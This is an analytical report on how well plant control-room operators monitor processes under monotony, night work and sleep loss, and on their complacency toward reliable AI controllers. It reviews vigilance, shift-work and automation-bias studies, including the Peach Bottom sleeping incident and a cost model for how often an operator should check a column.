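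For a plant, the size of these delays matters more than whether they are statistically significant. A 23-second delay is long for an air traffic controller but makes no difference to an operator who has two hours to find a stuck level sensor. Even the worst of these displays produced delays under a minute.

An operator could lapse for much longer, though. Thackray and colleagues showed their students a signal every three minutes on average, which gave them a regular reason to keep looking. Howell's results suggest that lapses grow longer when signals are rare and the display is crowded, and a control room has rarer signals and more to look at than any of these displays. The students also knew to look for 999. A fouled heat exchanger produces no such distinctive signal, so an operator looking straight at its steam trend may see nothing wrong.

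### What experience changes

Laboratory studies of students can't show how someone with ten years at the same console monitors it. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, studied 38 men who controlled electricity distribution networks from four Australian control rooms and had nearly nine years' experience on average. They focused on cues, which are learned links between something on the display and what it usually means. For example, a controller might know that a certain pattern of failed circuit breakers points to a particular fault.

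The controllers first took an online test of how well they used cues. In one part, they had to find the trouble spot in a diagram of a substation as quickly as possible. In another, a diagram disappeared after 20 to 60 seconds and they had to identify the problem. Then, during two 20-minute periods of ordinary work, they wore eye-tracking glasses and a forehead sensor that measured oxygen in the front of the brain. A larger rise in oxygen there usually means more mental effort. In both periods, oxygen rose less in the controllers who were better at using cues, although their eye movements were no different from the others'.

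The researchers concluded that skilled use of cues makes watching less tiring. This seems plausible, but they measured effort rather than detection. A small rise in oxygen could mean that a controller was working efficiently or paying little attention. An earlier rail-control simulation supports the first reading, because people who used cues well showed a smaller rise in oxygen and also performed better. In another rail simulation, adding a second task harmed only the people who used cues poorly. However, the trains in these simulations followed repeating patterns that participants could learn. Experience should help most with faults that resemble earlier ones, and many of the faults left to a plant operator have never been seen before.

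Experience does not remove the effect of monotony either. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, tested ten professional air traffic controllers on a 45-minute simulation based on real traffic at Munich, in which automation did most of the work. They reported that performance fell as vigilance declined. Brain activity patterns that identified this decline in students taking the PVT, the reaction-time test described earlier, also identified it in the controllers, with up to 84 percent accuracy. But the researchers had designed the simulation to be monotonous, and a change in brain activity does not necessarily mean that a controller will miss an aircraft. Maille (2022) notes that in supervisory work, vigilance can vary without directly affecting performance.

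Field studies of Canadian nuclear operators suggest a larger role for experience. Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns saw operators create their own reminders and cues instead of relying on the displays as designed. These can change what an operator has to detect. For example, an operator who thinks a feed valve is open too far can set a temporary alarm just above its present position. If the valve keeps opening, a horn will sound, so nobody has to keep watching it. A note on the console can serve as a similar reminder for the next shift.

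But people only set reminders for things that already worry them. If nobody suspects that a tank is leaking, nobody will set an alarm on its feed valve. The reminders are therefore good evidence that operators can follow up a suspicion for hours without staring at a gauge, but little evidence of how often operators become suspicious.

### Is the decrement a product of the laboratory?

Peter Hancock, a psychologist who studies how people work with machines, argued in 2013 that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. He called it iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment. In his view, researchers build displays that bore people and give them no control over what they do, then record the decline that follows. In 1998, Moray and Haudegond had reported no decrement in a complex task whose state kept changing.

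Operators at a real console can choose where to look, compare instruments, call a colleague or walk to another panel, while Mackworth's observers could only watch the pointer. Experiments with simulated drone missions have tested more directly whether being able to act on a signal matters. Joel Warm and his colleagues found that people became worse at detecting threat warnings during a mission of about half an hour. In a follow-up, people could destroy each threat they detected, and the decrement disappeared.

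Showing that a decrement is absent is harder than showing that one is present. If detection fell from 90 to 80 percent during a watch, an experiment would need about 200 signals early in the watch and 200 late in it to have an 80 percent chance of showing the drop. A simulation can rarely include that many faults and stay realistic, so a finding of no decrement in a complex task is often compatible with a modest one. The FAA experiment had enough signals, but they were so easy to see that the hit rate could hardly fall, and only the response times could show a change.

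Warm and his colleagues objected more broadly that automation moves operators from controlling a process to watching it, which makes a decrement more likely however good the display is. If they are right, plants are becoming more like the laboratory. Hancock's argument implies that operators stay attentive partly because they have something to do, so in that case it is also a warning about AI controllers. On that account, when the AI controller at Yokkaichi took over operators' valve adjustments, it removed some of the activity that protects them from the decrement.

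Hancock's critique is therefore more reassuring about a plant where operators still do much of the work than about a highly automated one. It also concerns only the decline in vigilance during a watch. Even if he is right about that, an operator could still miss most slow drifts from the start of the watch to the end.

### Which result to expect

The most important factor is whether a fault triggers an alarm. If it does, the MIT results suggest that the operator's response may get worse over several hours on watch, especially with distractions, though by much less than the raw percentages imply. Without an alarm, the operator has to look at the right instrument and see that something is wrong. If the sign is obvious and stays on the screen, as 999 did, people catch nearly all such faults for at least two hours. If the sign is brief, they will often be looking elsewhere when it appears.

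Freedom to explore helps only if operators use it to look at the plant. The MIT volunteers could look wherever they liked, and they spent nearly half their time on other things. Mackworth's observers had no such freedom and probably watched more steadily, but they could not follow up a suspicion. Operators at a real console are therefore likely to show a smaller decline in vigilance than observers in the clock test, but also to leave any given instrument unwatched for more of the time.

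Expert operators should recognise familiar faults faster and may tire less while monitoring. None of these studies shows that experts detect unfamiliar faults better, or that they keep watching a quiet display for longer than students do.

The evidence is thinnest on long hours. Sessions lasted up to two hours for the FAA's students, three for Adams's volunteers and four for the students at MIT, and the power controllers wore their sensors for only 20 minutes at a time. None of these studies covers the second half of a twelve-hour shift, even in daytime.

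The table applies these points to four faults during the first few hours of a day shift.

| Fault | Closest evidence | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Feed pump stops and a horn sounds | The MIT simulation | The operator notices, but may respond slowly if they are distracted or out of practice |
| A reading changes to an impossible value and sets off no alarm | The FAA radar study | The operator catches it soon after looking at that screen, with longer delays if the displays are crowded |
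| A pressure reading jumps for two seconds | Time spent looking away at MIT | The operator misses it about half the time or more |
| Level sensor sticks close to its setpoint | Field observation, which does not count misses | Detection depends on whether the operator checks a second instrument, much more than on time since the last break |

The last row matters most for an AI-controlled column but has the weakest evidence. No study described here planted a fault of that kind and counted how many experienced operators found it.

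### Bainbridge's half-hour

How soon detection starts to fall depends on the display, and these studies don't support half an hour as a general limit. On the FAA's screens, people watching up to eight aircraft did as well in the last half-hour of a two-hour session as in the first. In the Florida gauge task, detection may have started to fall within five minutes. A plant that rotated its operators every 30 minutes would be relying on a number with no special meaning for its own console.

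However, Bainbridge limited her claim to sources "on which very little happens", and a signal appeared on the FAA's screens every three minutes. The MIT simulation is a better test because very little happened on its screens. The volunteers turned away from them 44 percent of the time despite the chance of a $250 bonus, which supports her view that people don't keep their eyes on a quiet display. But the researchers gave a single average for the whole period, so the volunteers may have been looking away a good deal from the start, rather than only after the first half-hour.

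Her conclusion that monitoring must be left to alarms is sound for brief signs and for faults that need a response within minutes. It is too strong for slow faults, because an operator can notice that a valve has moved since the morning by checking it a few times during the shift and remembering, or looking up, its earlier position.

Until a plant has its own figures, a manager could assume that operators look at a quiet display for about half of the watch. This is a rough estimate based on students in a laboratory, and experienced operators may do better or worse. The Australian power controllers wore eye-tracking glasses during normal work, so a plant could replace the estimate by measuring its own operators the same way over a few ordinary shifts.

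## Allowing for night work and lost sleep

Most of the people in these studies were rested and working during the day, so the results may overstate how well operators perform on a night shift. A sleepy operator looks at the instruments less, takes in less when looking, and may sleep through a fault that a rested operator would catch easily. Sleep researchers can predict fairly well how sleepy an average person will be at a given hour, but they have much less evidence on how many faults a sleepy operator misses.

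### Why operators get sleepy

The body clock makes people most alert in the late afternoon and least alert at about 05:00, even when they have slept well. Being awake for many hours lowers alertness further. A night shift usually starts 10 to 16 hours after the worker got up, compared with one or two hours for a morning shift (Åkerstedt, Folkard and Portin, 2004, *Predictions from the Three-Process Model of Alertness*).

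Night workers also sleep too little. They go to bed just as the body clock begins to raise alertness, and people who go to bed between morning and noon sleep only about four and a half hours. Early day shifts also shorten sleep, because most people find it very hard to fall asleep early in the evening. Åkerstedt and colleagues doubt that short sleep is the main cause of sleepiness on night shifts, since losing the last two or three hours of an eight-hour sleep seems to do little harm. However, the losses build up over several days.

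People are groggy just after waking, which researchers call sleep inertia. In a control room, this matters mainly when an alarm wakes an operator who has nodded off.

### The three-process model

Simon Folkard and Torbjörn Åkerstedt combined these causes in the three-process model of alertness, first presented in 1987. It uses the time of day and hours slept to predict how alert an average person will feel. According to Åkerstedt's memoir, *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)*, the model is now the core of a Boeing program that advises airlines on crew rosters.

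Alertness in the model normally runs from 1 to 21, where 3 is extreme sleepiness and 14 is high alertness. Below about 7, people's eyes begin to roll slowly, an early sign of sleep.

Process S depends on sleep. It is about 14 when a person wakes from a full night's sleep, then falls towards a floor of 2.4, quickly at first and more slowly later:

S = 2.4 + (S₀ − 2.4) × e^(−0.0353t)

Here S₀ is the value on waking and t is the number of hours awake. During sleep, S climbs back towards 14.3. Process C is the body clock, a wave that peaks at 16:48 and adds or subtracts up to 2.5 points, where T is the time of day in hours:

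C = 2.5 × cos[2π(T − 16.8)/24]

Process W is sleep inertia, which lowers the total by 5.7 points on waking and then fades. Åkerstedt and Folkard later added a term for the afternoon dip in alertness, which lowers the total by at most one point. The example below leaves out both terms.

Suppose an operator wakes at 07:00 after eight hours' sleep, spends the day at home without a nap, and starts the first of several night shifts that evening. The operator has been awake for 3 hours at 10:00 and for 21.5 hours at 04:30 the next morning. After the shift, the operator sleeps from 08:00 to 12:30 and then works a second night.

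| | 10:00 at home | 04:30, first night | 04:30, second night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours awake | 3 | 21.5 | 16 |
| S | 12.8 | 7.8 | 7.2 |
| C | −0.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Alertness (S + C) | 12.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Predicted rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale | 4.2 | 7.4 | 7.7 |

Between 10:00 and 04:30 on the first night, alertness falls by seven points, five from the hours awake and two from the body clock. On the second night the operator has been awake for less time but is slightly sleepier, because S recovered to only 10.8 in four and a half hours of sleep. That figure comes from a later version of the model, which limits recovery after heavy sleep loss to about 0.8 points an hour. Without the limit, S would have reached 13.0 and the operator would have appeared more alert on the second night than on the first.

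Many operators will start their first night in better condition than this operator. Rosa found in *Napping at Home and Alertness on the Job in Rotating Shift Workers* that most napping took place before the first night shift of the week.

The last row of the table converts alertness to a sleepiness rating with a formula from *Validating and Extending the Three Process Model of Alertness in Airline Operations* (2014). Ingre, Van Leeuwen and colleagues collected sleep logs and sleepiness ratings from 136 airline crew and found that, for the version of the model with only S and C, the best formula was 9.83 − 0.46 × alertness. A rating of 4 means "rather alert", 7 means sleepy but with no effort to stay awake, and 8 means sleepy with some effort to stay awake.

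The airline data also show the limits of such predictions. The crew's body clocks peaked at about 15:00 on average, which would put the low nearer 03:00 than 05:00. One person in ten would rate themselves at least 1.1 points sleepier than the average, which at 04:30 on the first night means a rating of at least 8.5, close to fighting sleep. The residual errors that Ingre and colleagues report imply that S and C explain only about a quarter of the variation in each person's ratings. The model is therefore better at comparing rosters than at judging whether a particular operator is fit to work on a given night.

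Adding sleep inertia made the predictions worse, apparently because the standard formula exaggerates it. Crew did, however, feel a little sleepier than predicted in their first hour awake. Ingre and colleagues suggest that inertia mainly follows a forced awakening after serious sleep loss, which was rare in their data. An operator woken by a horn at 04:30 is in that situation, so plant managers should still expect the operator to be slow and confused for the first few minutes.

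### From sleepiness to missed signals

Åkerstedt and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with results from a 30-minute vigilance test taken by 12 people during 64 hours without sleep. The average number of signals detected, out of 32 per test, was about 3.8 plus 1.9 for every point of predicted alertness. By that formula, our operator would detect 27 signals (85 percent) at 10:00 and 14 (44 percent) at 04:30 on the first night.

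People would therefore detect brief signals about half as well at 04:30. This is a useful rough allowance, but it is based on the average of 12 people doing one laboratory task, and some of the data come from people who had missed two nights' sleep. Hit rates alone also don't show why people missed the signals.

### Jensen's study of reactor operators

In *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen (2015) reports sitting in a nuclear plant's control room for nine eight-hour shifts, three each of days, evenings and nights. The night shift ran from 23:00 to 07:00. Every 20 minutes he gave each participating reactor operator a form. The operators rated their workload over the past 20 minutes from 0 (nothing to do) to 12 (overloaded), and their alertness from 1 to 9, where 5 meant as alert as at the start of the shift. Jensen collected 560 pairs of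 ratings.

| Half of shift | Average alertness | Change in alertness per workload point | Probability of such a slope by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, first | 5.94 | −0.16 | 0.008 |
| Day, second | 6.26 | −0.12 | 0.101 |
| Evening, first | 5.49 | +0.09 | 0.027 |
| Evening, second | 5.45 | +0.19 | 0.003 |
| Night, first | 5.46 | −0.11 | 0.105 |
| Night, second | 4.83 | +0.37 | 0.001 |

Operators gave a rating of 2 or 3 only 19 times. Jensen judged from watching them that these operators were struggling to stay awake. All 19 ratings came on night shifts, between 03:00 and 06:40, and from all three night crews. They made up nearly one in five of the ratings given in the second half of the night.

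Seventeen of the 19 followed 20 minutes in which the operator had rated workload at 3 or less. In the second half of the night, alertness rose by 0.37 points for each point of workload. The fitted line predicts an alertness rating of 4.0 for an operator with nothing to do and 5.5 for one with moderate activity (a workload of 4). Jensen concluded that managers should keep operators busy with work or other stimulating activities.

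The count of 17 out of 19 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Jensen does not report how often workload was low on the night shift as a whole. If operators rated nine in ten night periods at 3 or less, about 17 of any 19 ratings would follow a quiet period. The slope is better evidence, but workload accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in alertness during those hours. The slope is based on 95 ratings from at most nine operators over three nights. Jensen's test treated these ratings as independent, so the true probability of getting such a slope by chance is higher than 0.001. Sleepiness may also reduce workload, if tired operators put off jobs that can wait.

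Jensen measured how alert operators felt and did not test whether they noticed anything. The scale was also relative, so an operator who arrived exhausted and stayed exhausted would have circled 5 all night. Being busy did not always help, and in the first half of the day shift, operators felt less alert after busier periods.

The ratings are much older than the 2015 paper, which does not give their date. In *Alertness-Supporting Activities for Control Room Operators in Automated Industrial Plants*, Jensen (1999) thanks the same NRC project managers and gives the contract number as NRC-04-94-086. If the 94 stands for 1994 and both papers came from that contract, Jensen collected the ratings between about 1994 and 1999. Body clocks have not changed since then, but many control rooms now have less routine work.

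The 1999 paper also suggests that the kind of work affects alertness. Nine operators rated how well 16 activities kept them alert between 03:00 and 06:40, on a scale from 0 to 100. Passively monitoring a stable system averaged 22, the second-lowest score, and studying for a licensing exam averaged 10, the lowest. A supervisor who has operators study for exams in the time an AI controller frees up may therefore make them less alert.

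### Evidence from other plants

A larger set of ratings doesn't show Jensen's pattern. For *Controller Cognitive Workload Levels and Fatigue*, Terranova, Alday and colleagues collected hourly ratings from 366 pipeline controllers working 12-hour day and night shifts in 19 control rooms. Among hours of lower workload, those when controllers were fighting sleep had an average workload of 4.8 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.7 for hours when they felt extremely alert. If quiet work were the main cause of sleepiness, the sleepiest hours should have had the lowest average, but the lowest, 3.9, was for hours when controllers felt neither alert nor sleepy.

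Two differences may explain this. Terranova and colleagues did not separate day from night in this comparison, whereas Jensen found that being busy clearly helped only late in the evening and late at night. Terranova's workload score also included effort and frustration, so an hour spent fighting sleep may have scored as hard work. The pipeline ratings therefore don't refute Jensen's result, but they show that it may not hold for operators in general.

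Recordings of brain activity avoid the problems of self-rating. Åkerstedt and colleagues fitted 25 three-shift workers in a process industry with portable recorders for one afternoon shift and one night shift. Five fell asleep during the night shift, but with so few people, the true share of workers who do so could be anywhere from 7 to 41 percent. The workers' ratings of sleepiness rose during the night but did not reach an extreme level, so someone who reports moderate sleepiness may still fall asleep.

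In the few minutes before each nap, the workers' alpha waves, which are common in relaxed or drowsy people, grew stronger. Theta waves, which usually go with deeper drowsiness, did not increase over the night. The researchers suggested that the workers held off most signs of sleepiness by keeping active or napping.

*The effects of sleep debt and monotonous work on sleepiness and performance* (2004) comes closest to separating the effects of lost sleep from those of dull work. Twelve process operators aged 28 to 56 each worked four 12-hour day shifts at a simulated distillation process. They slept either seven and a half or four hours the night before each shift, and the process ran at either a slow or a fast pace. Each shift included four 90-minute simulator sessions, each with 15 minutes of alarms.

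Brain and eye recordings showed that monotonous work made the operators about as sleepy as the short night did. They were less sleepy for a while during the alarms. Neither the short night nor the twelfth hour harmed their work or their scores on reaction-time and mental arithmetic tests.

That null result is mildly reassuring about alarms, but less so about silent faults. With 12 people, an experiment like this has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. The alarms also woke people up, whereas a drifting sensor would not. And the shifts were in daytime with frequent breaks, so the experiment did not test people at 04:30.

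### Eight-hour and twelve-hour shifts

A twelve-hour night shift from 18:15 to 06:15 and an eight-hour one from 23:00 to 07:00 both have someone at the console at 04:30. In the three-process model, shift length matters only through the sleep it allows. Åkerstedt and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no study had measured the effect of a long duty period while controlling for time of day, prior sleep and hours awake.

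*Effects of alternating 8- and 12-hour shifts on sleep, sleepiness, physical effort* (1998) followed 31 people at a power plant who worked eight-hour shifts on weekdays and twelve-hour shifts at weekends. They kept diaries, and about half took a reaction-time test while the rest did a vigilance task. Performance did not differ between the two shift lengths. People were sleepier on twelve-hour nights, when they did less physical work, but those whose physical effort was the same on both kinds of night were equally sleepy on both. People had slept longer and were less sleepy on twelve-hour morning shifts than on eight-hour ones.

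The researchers concluded that twelve-hour shifts probably do not cause extra sleepiness or worse performance. But all the long shifts were at weekends, when work was quieter, which could have hidden or produced differences. With about 15 people on each test, the study could also have missed a modest loss in performance. The finding about physical effort fits Jensen's result, and suggests that managers should worry about quiet weekend nights whatever the shift length.

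Rosa and colleagues at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found larger problems. They gave workers short tests at two sites that had changed from eight-hour to twelve-hour shifts. At a gas utility, ten months after the change, the extra four hours made performance and alertness worse, especially at night. At a continuous-process plant, seven months after the change, control-room operators did worse on the tests and felt more tired on the longer shifts. Their sleep logs showed a mild sleep debt by the end of the working week, but their test scores did not fall over the week.

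These results are hard to reconcile with those from the power plant, where people alternated between shift lengths every week. Rosa's workers had moved to a new schedule, and anything else that changed at the site in the meantime could have affected their scores. The popularity of twelve-hour schedules is also a poor guide to how sleepy they make people. *Human reliability and plant operating efficiency* (1992) cites an industry review in which both operators and managers rated these schedules overwhelmingly positively, but people who value extra days off may tolerate more sleepiness to keep them.

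The cautious assumption for a manager is that the last four hours of a twelve-hour night bring some extra loss of vigilance, though the evidence isn't good enough to estimate how much.

### Peach Bottom

A whole crew can fail at once, as happened at the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency received a report on 24 March 1987 that operators there were sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the company to shut down Unit 3 within 36 hours; Unit 2 was already down for refuelling. The NRC found that for at least five months operators and shift supervisors had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 23:00 and 07:00. Managers had either known and condoned it or should have known.

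Earlier, in June 1985, an NRC inspector had seen a reactor operator on the night shift sitting at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported NRC testimony that three of the four control-room staff had been asleep at the same time on at least two occasions.

The NRC treated the sleeping as misconduct, saying it showed "a total disregard for performing licensed duties", and proposed fines for the company and 33 operators. The *Case Study* attributes it to a breakdown in management combined with disrupted body clocks and fatigue. Both explanations can be true. Five of the 25 process workers with recorders fell asleep even though they knew they were being studied, so falling asleep on a night shift is not necessarily a sign of bad character. But people who keep sleeping on shift for months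 while their supervisors look on have also stopped trying to stay awake.

Having several people in a control room at night protects a plant less than it seems to. If four people were each asleep a tenth of the time and dozed independently, three or more would be asleep together only about 1/270 of the time. But they share the same hour, the same quiet room and often the same roster, so they will tend to doze at the same times. Multiplying their individual chances of being asleep therefore greatly underestimates the chance that most of the crew is asleep at once.

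### Do night work and monotony add or multiply?

Suppose a rested operator with varied work catches a certain brief sign 90 percent of the time, and that either night work or monotony alone would reduce this to 70 percent. An operator facing both would catch it 50 percent of the time if the losses add, or 54 percent if each multiplies detection by 70/90. Detection could be far lower, perhaps 20 percent, if the two interact, with monotony doing little harm to a rested person but sending a tired one to sleep. These numbers are invented, but they show why the rough size of the combined loss depends more on whether the two interact than on whether their effects add or multiply.

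Jensen's slopes suggest that workload and time of day interact. On his lines, an operator with nothing to do would rate their alertness at 6.6 in the first half of the day shift and 4.0 in the second half of the night, a fall of 2.6 points. A busy operator with a workload of 6 would go from 5.7 to 6.2. If the two effects simply added, both operators' ratings would change by the same amount. The difference between the slopes is about four times its standard error, and would still be about twice the standard error if the repeated ratings from each person made the true error twice as large. But Jensen does not report how often anyone was that busy late at night, so the 6.2 may lie beyond most of his data.

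A plausible mechanism is that activity hides existing sleepiness. Åkerstedt and colleagues left monotony out of their equations because conditions at work change too quickly. Instead, they marked a risk zone to show how low alertness could be after, for example, 30 minutes in a sleep-inducing situation. They also found that the demands of take-off and landing raised tired aircrew from low to high alertness while those demands lasted. If so, an operator at 04:30 is equally tired whether busy or idle, but the tiredness shows during quiet work.

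To settle the question, researchers would need to count missed anomalies on busy days, quiet days, busy nights and quiet nights. None of the studies above did this. The distillation experiment combined two levels of sleep with two levels of activity, which is the right kind of design, but it ran only during the day and included no planted silent faults.

Until someone runs that experiment, a manager could halve the daytime estimate for a brief, silent sign between about 03:00 and 07:00. The vigilance test behind this figure was monotonous, so a further deduction for monotony would count some of the same loss twice. For longer faults, the allowance depends on how much of the available time falls in those hours. If someone must notice a stuck level sensor within two hours, all of that time falls in those hours only when the sensor sticks between 03:00 and 05:00, which is one-twelfth of the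 day. A leak that someone must notice within two days will also be on the screen during two day shifts, so sleepiness on one night matters much less.

### Warning signs a supervisor can check

| When | What to check | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | What time the operator last woke up | In the model, even a fully rested person who got up before about 14:30 falls below 7 by 04:30 |
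| Before the shift | How long they slept, and how many short sleeps they have had in a row | Sleep loss builds up over several days |
| From 03:00 to 07:00 | Whether the last 20 minutes were quiet | Most of the lowest ratings in Jensen's study followed low workload |
| From 03:00 to 07:00 | Closed eyes, a head tilted back, or long spells without moving | The NRC inspector saw the first two at Peach Bottom almost two years before the shutdown |
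| From 03:00 to 07:00 | Slow answers to radio calls, late log entries, or screens that nobody has changed | They may mean that the operator has stopped following the plant |
| From 03:00 to 07:00 | Whether the whole crew has gone quiet | Colleagues who are equally tired may not notice that one of them is asleep |

The signs in the fifth row come from common sense, and none of these studies tested how well they predict a missed fault. Their absence is also weaker evidence than their presence, because an operator can look awake while taking in very little.

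Night-shift supervisors have the same body clock as their crews, and at Peach Bottom supervisors were among those sleeping, so someone outside the crew should make some of the checks. The *Case Study* reports that NRC inspectors had to spend about a tenth of their time on unannounced night visits to control rooms. A water or gas company with one operator at night could have a rested person at another site call at irregular times and ask for a current reading.

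The questions about sleep, like sleepiness ratings, are useful only if operators can answer honestly without risking a fine or a lost shift.

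## Allowing for complacency towards a reliable controller

The allowance for night work does not cover complacency, which can affect a rested operator at midday. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant, so showing it requires knowing both how often a person checks and how often they should. Experiments have mostly measured the share of automation failures that people catch instead, and psychologists still disagree about how much checking is enough.

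### Failures in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

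The routine's reliability was the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people this stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people caught substantially fewer of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant than when it switched. When monitoring was the only task, however, people caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability changed.

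The single-task result makes an ordinary vigilance decrement an unlikely cause of the missed failures. If people had missed them only because they had been watching for 20 minutes, they should also have missed them when monitoring was their only task. The misses seem to have depended on both having other work and using automation that behaved the same way all the time.

The experiment compared automation of constant reliability with automation whose reliability changed. The constant condition included routines that were consistently poor, so the experiment does not show that people check reliable automation less than unreliable automation. An AI controller that runs a column the same way in every season resembles the constant condition. A plant would not deliberately make its controller less reliable every ten minutes to keep the operator alert.

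Ordinary learning may be enough to produce these results. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model of a person working with automation, using a network of simple units whose connections change with experience. The model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability, the effect of task complexity, and the effect of periodically returning the task to the person. This suggests that complacency doesn't require laziness or a bad attitude, though reproducing known findings is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

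### When the automation fails only once

The 1993 participants saw the automation fail repeatedly. Its reliability was a percentage that could change every ten minutes, so each ten-minute block must have contained several malfunctions. Anyone paying attention would have learned within the first session that the routine needed watching. Operators at the ENEOS column have not had that experience, since the company reports no model-related problems in more than four years.

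*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) reports an experiment in which the automation failed only once. Detection depended on the complexity of the person's task and on when the failure occurred. People were less likely to catch the failure after they had been watching for longer, which is a vigilance effect.

This makes the 1993 single-task result less reassuring for a quiet control room. The participants had only one thing to watch, but they also saw failures often, and Howell's experiments suggested that frequent signals tend to keep people looking. People with a single task may do worse if they see one failure instead of dozens.

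Single-failure experiments need many participants because each person either detects the one failure or misses it. To have an 80 percent chance of showing that detection had dropped from 80 to 50 percent, a researcher would need about 40 people in each condition. The failure also has to happen within a laboratory session, after people have worked with the automation for only an hour or so. They have had little time to build trust and may still suspect that the researchers have arranged for something to go wrong.

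### Is a quiet control room a single-task setting?

Even if complacency appears only when people have several tasks, it could still arise in a quiet control room. The single task in the 1993 study was to watch one set of systems on one screen for half an hour. A control-room operator has many screens, and even a quiet day brings tests, phone calls and administrative work. None of these is demanding, but each gives the operator a reason to look away from the column.

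Activities unrelated to the plant can also compete for an operator's attention. The MIT volunteers had only one simulated reactor to look after, yet they often turned to other things. Operators stop watching the column only when something else is more rewarding, which can be a book or a conversation.

In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton describe another possible danger of light work. Under their Malleable Attentional Resources Theory, a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls, so someone with little to do has less attention available when something happens. If so, an operator could monitor a quiet column badly even with nothing competing for their attention. Participants monitored efficiently in the 1993 single-task condition, which is evidence against a strong version of this theory unless the frequent failures kept their workload up.

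How far the 1993 result applies may depend on how much of a plant is automated. Suppose an operator looks after six columns and an AI controller runs one of them. The other five still need adjusting every 15 minutes, as the ENEOS column used to, so the operator has both manual tasks and a reliable automated one to monitor. This combination produced complacency in the simulation. Once AI controllers run all six columns, no manual adjustments draw the operator's attention away, and boredom and sleepiness become the larger worries. Good monitoring after the last column is automated therefore doesn't show that monitoring was good during the changeover, or vice versa.

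Parasuraman and Riley, who reviewed research on how people use automation, list workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring. A quiet control room has a low workload but highly reliable and consistent automation. Complacency is likely there, but its size is unknown because no experiment described here combined very light work with automation that had gone years without a failure.

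### A shift of attention

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation in 2010 that fits most of these findings. In their account, people divide limited attention among their tasks. When an automated task seems to be going well, they shift attention from it to the tasks that need them, and so they miss a failure because they were looking or thinking elsewhere when it showed. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

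With experience, operators tend to check even less, because a skipped check almost never matters. At the imaginary six-column console, where a silent fault occurs about once in 48 shifts, an operator who stopped checking would get through the other 47 with no sign that the checks were needed. Even in the 48th, the fault might last for days and the next crew might find it.

Automation bias is a related problem in which people accept wrong advice from an automated aid. They may do nothing because the aid has not warned them, which is an error of omission, or act on a wrong warning, which is an error of commission. At TotalEnergies' refinery, an operator might assume that steam pressure was steady because the software had forecast no dip, or switch off equipment because the software had wrongly forecast one, despite steady readings on the screen.

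Parasuraman and Manzey thought that complacency and automation bias arise from the same process, since in both cases the person fails to look at, or to weigh, evidence that would show the automation is wrong. A plant still has to distinguish them because complacency is measured by how often operators look at the process, and automation bias by the decisions they make after receiving advice.

The ENEOS project had two stages, each with a different risk. In the first, the controller only recommended settings, and an operator might approve a bad one. In the second, the controller moved the valves itself, and operators might stop watching the column. Good decisions in the first stage are weak evidence of good monitoring in the second, because typing in each setting gave operators a reason to look at the column.

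### How often should an operator look?

In a 2000 paper, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that researchers were calling people complacent without saying how often they should have checked. Someone who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be using their time well. Even someone who checks exactly as often as they should will miss some failures, so a miss does not prove complacency. *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations by the consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that the charge of complacency serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

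A simple calculation shows what a standard might look like. Suppose a check of the column takes one minute of an operator's time at $50 an hour, or about 83 cents. Once a year the controller settles on a setting that wastes $20 of steam an hour until someone notices. If the operator checks every T hours, the fault will last T/2 hours on average before the next check. Frequent checks cost time and infrequent ones waste steam, and the total cost is lowest when:

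T = √(2c/(λk))

Here c is the cost of a check, λ is the number of faults per hour, and k is the loss per hour while the fault lasts. With these figures T is 27 hours. If the controller were four times as reliable, T would double to 54 hours. An operator who used to adjust the column every 15 minutes and now looks at it once a day would be checking about as often as this fault warrants.

The answer is different for a fault with a deadline. Suppose a stuck level sensor makes a tank overflow after two hours, and a sensor sticks once every three years. Checking every two hours catches every case, but it takes 13,140 one-minute checks for each stuck sensor, or 219 hours of work, which costs about $11,000. The operator should check every two hours if an overflow costs more than that, and otherwise this fault doesn't justify any checks. Checking every four hours costs half as much and catches half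 as many cases, so it is never better than both checking every two hours and not checking at all. The right interval is therefore still two hours if the sensor sticks only once in thirty years, provided that an overflow costs more than about $110,000.

An operator who checks once a day could therefore be doing well by the first calculation and badly by the second, on the same column with the same controller. Whether the operator checks "less often than warranted" depends on which faults are counted and how serious they are, and operators seldom see this information. They also have little experience from which to judge how often the controller fails. With five crews on the roster, each operator is on shift only about a fifth of the time, so four years of smooth running gives them less than ten months of their own experience.

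*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to set a standard for attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The researchers assigned a penalty to each pattern of attention and found that the pattern with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. Deadlines like that of the overflowing tank can produce such a result, though this one may depend on the penalties the researchers chose.

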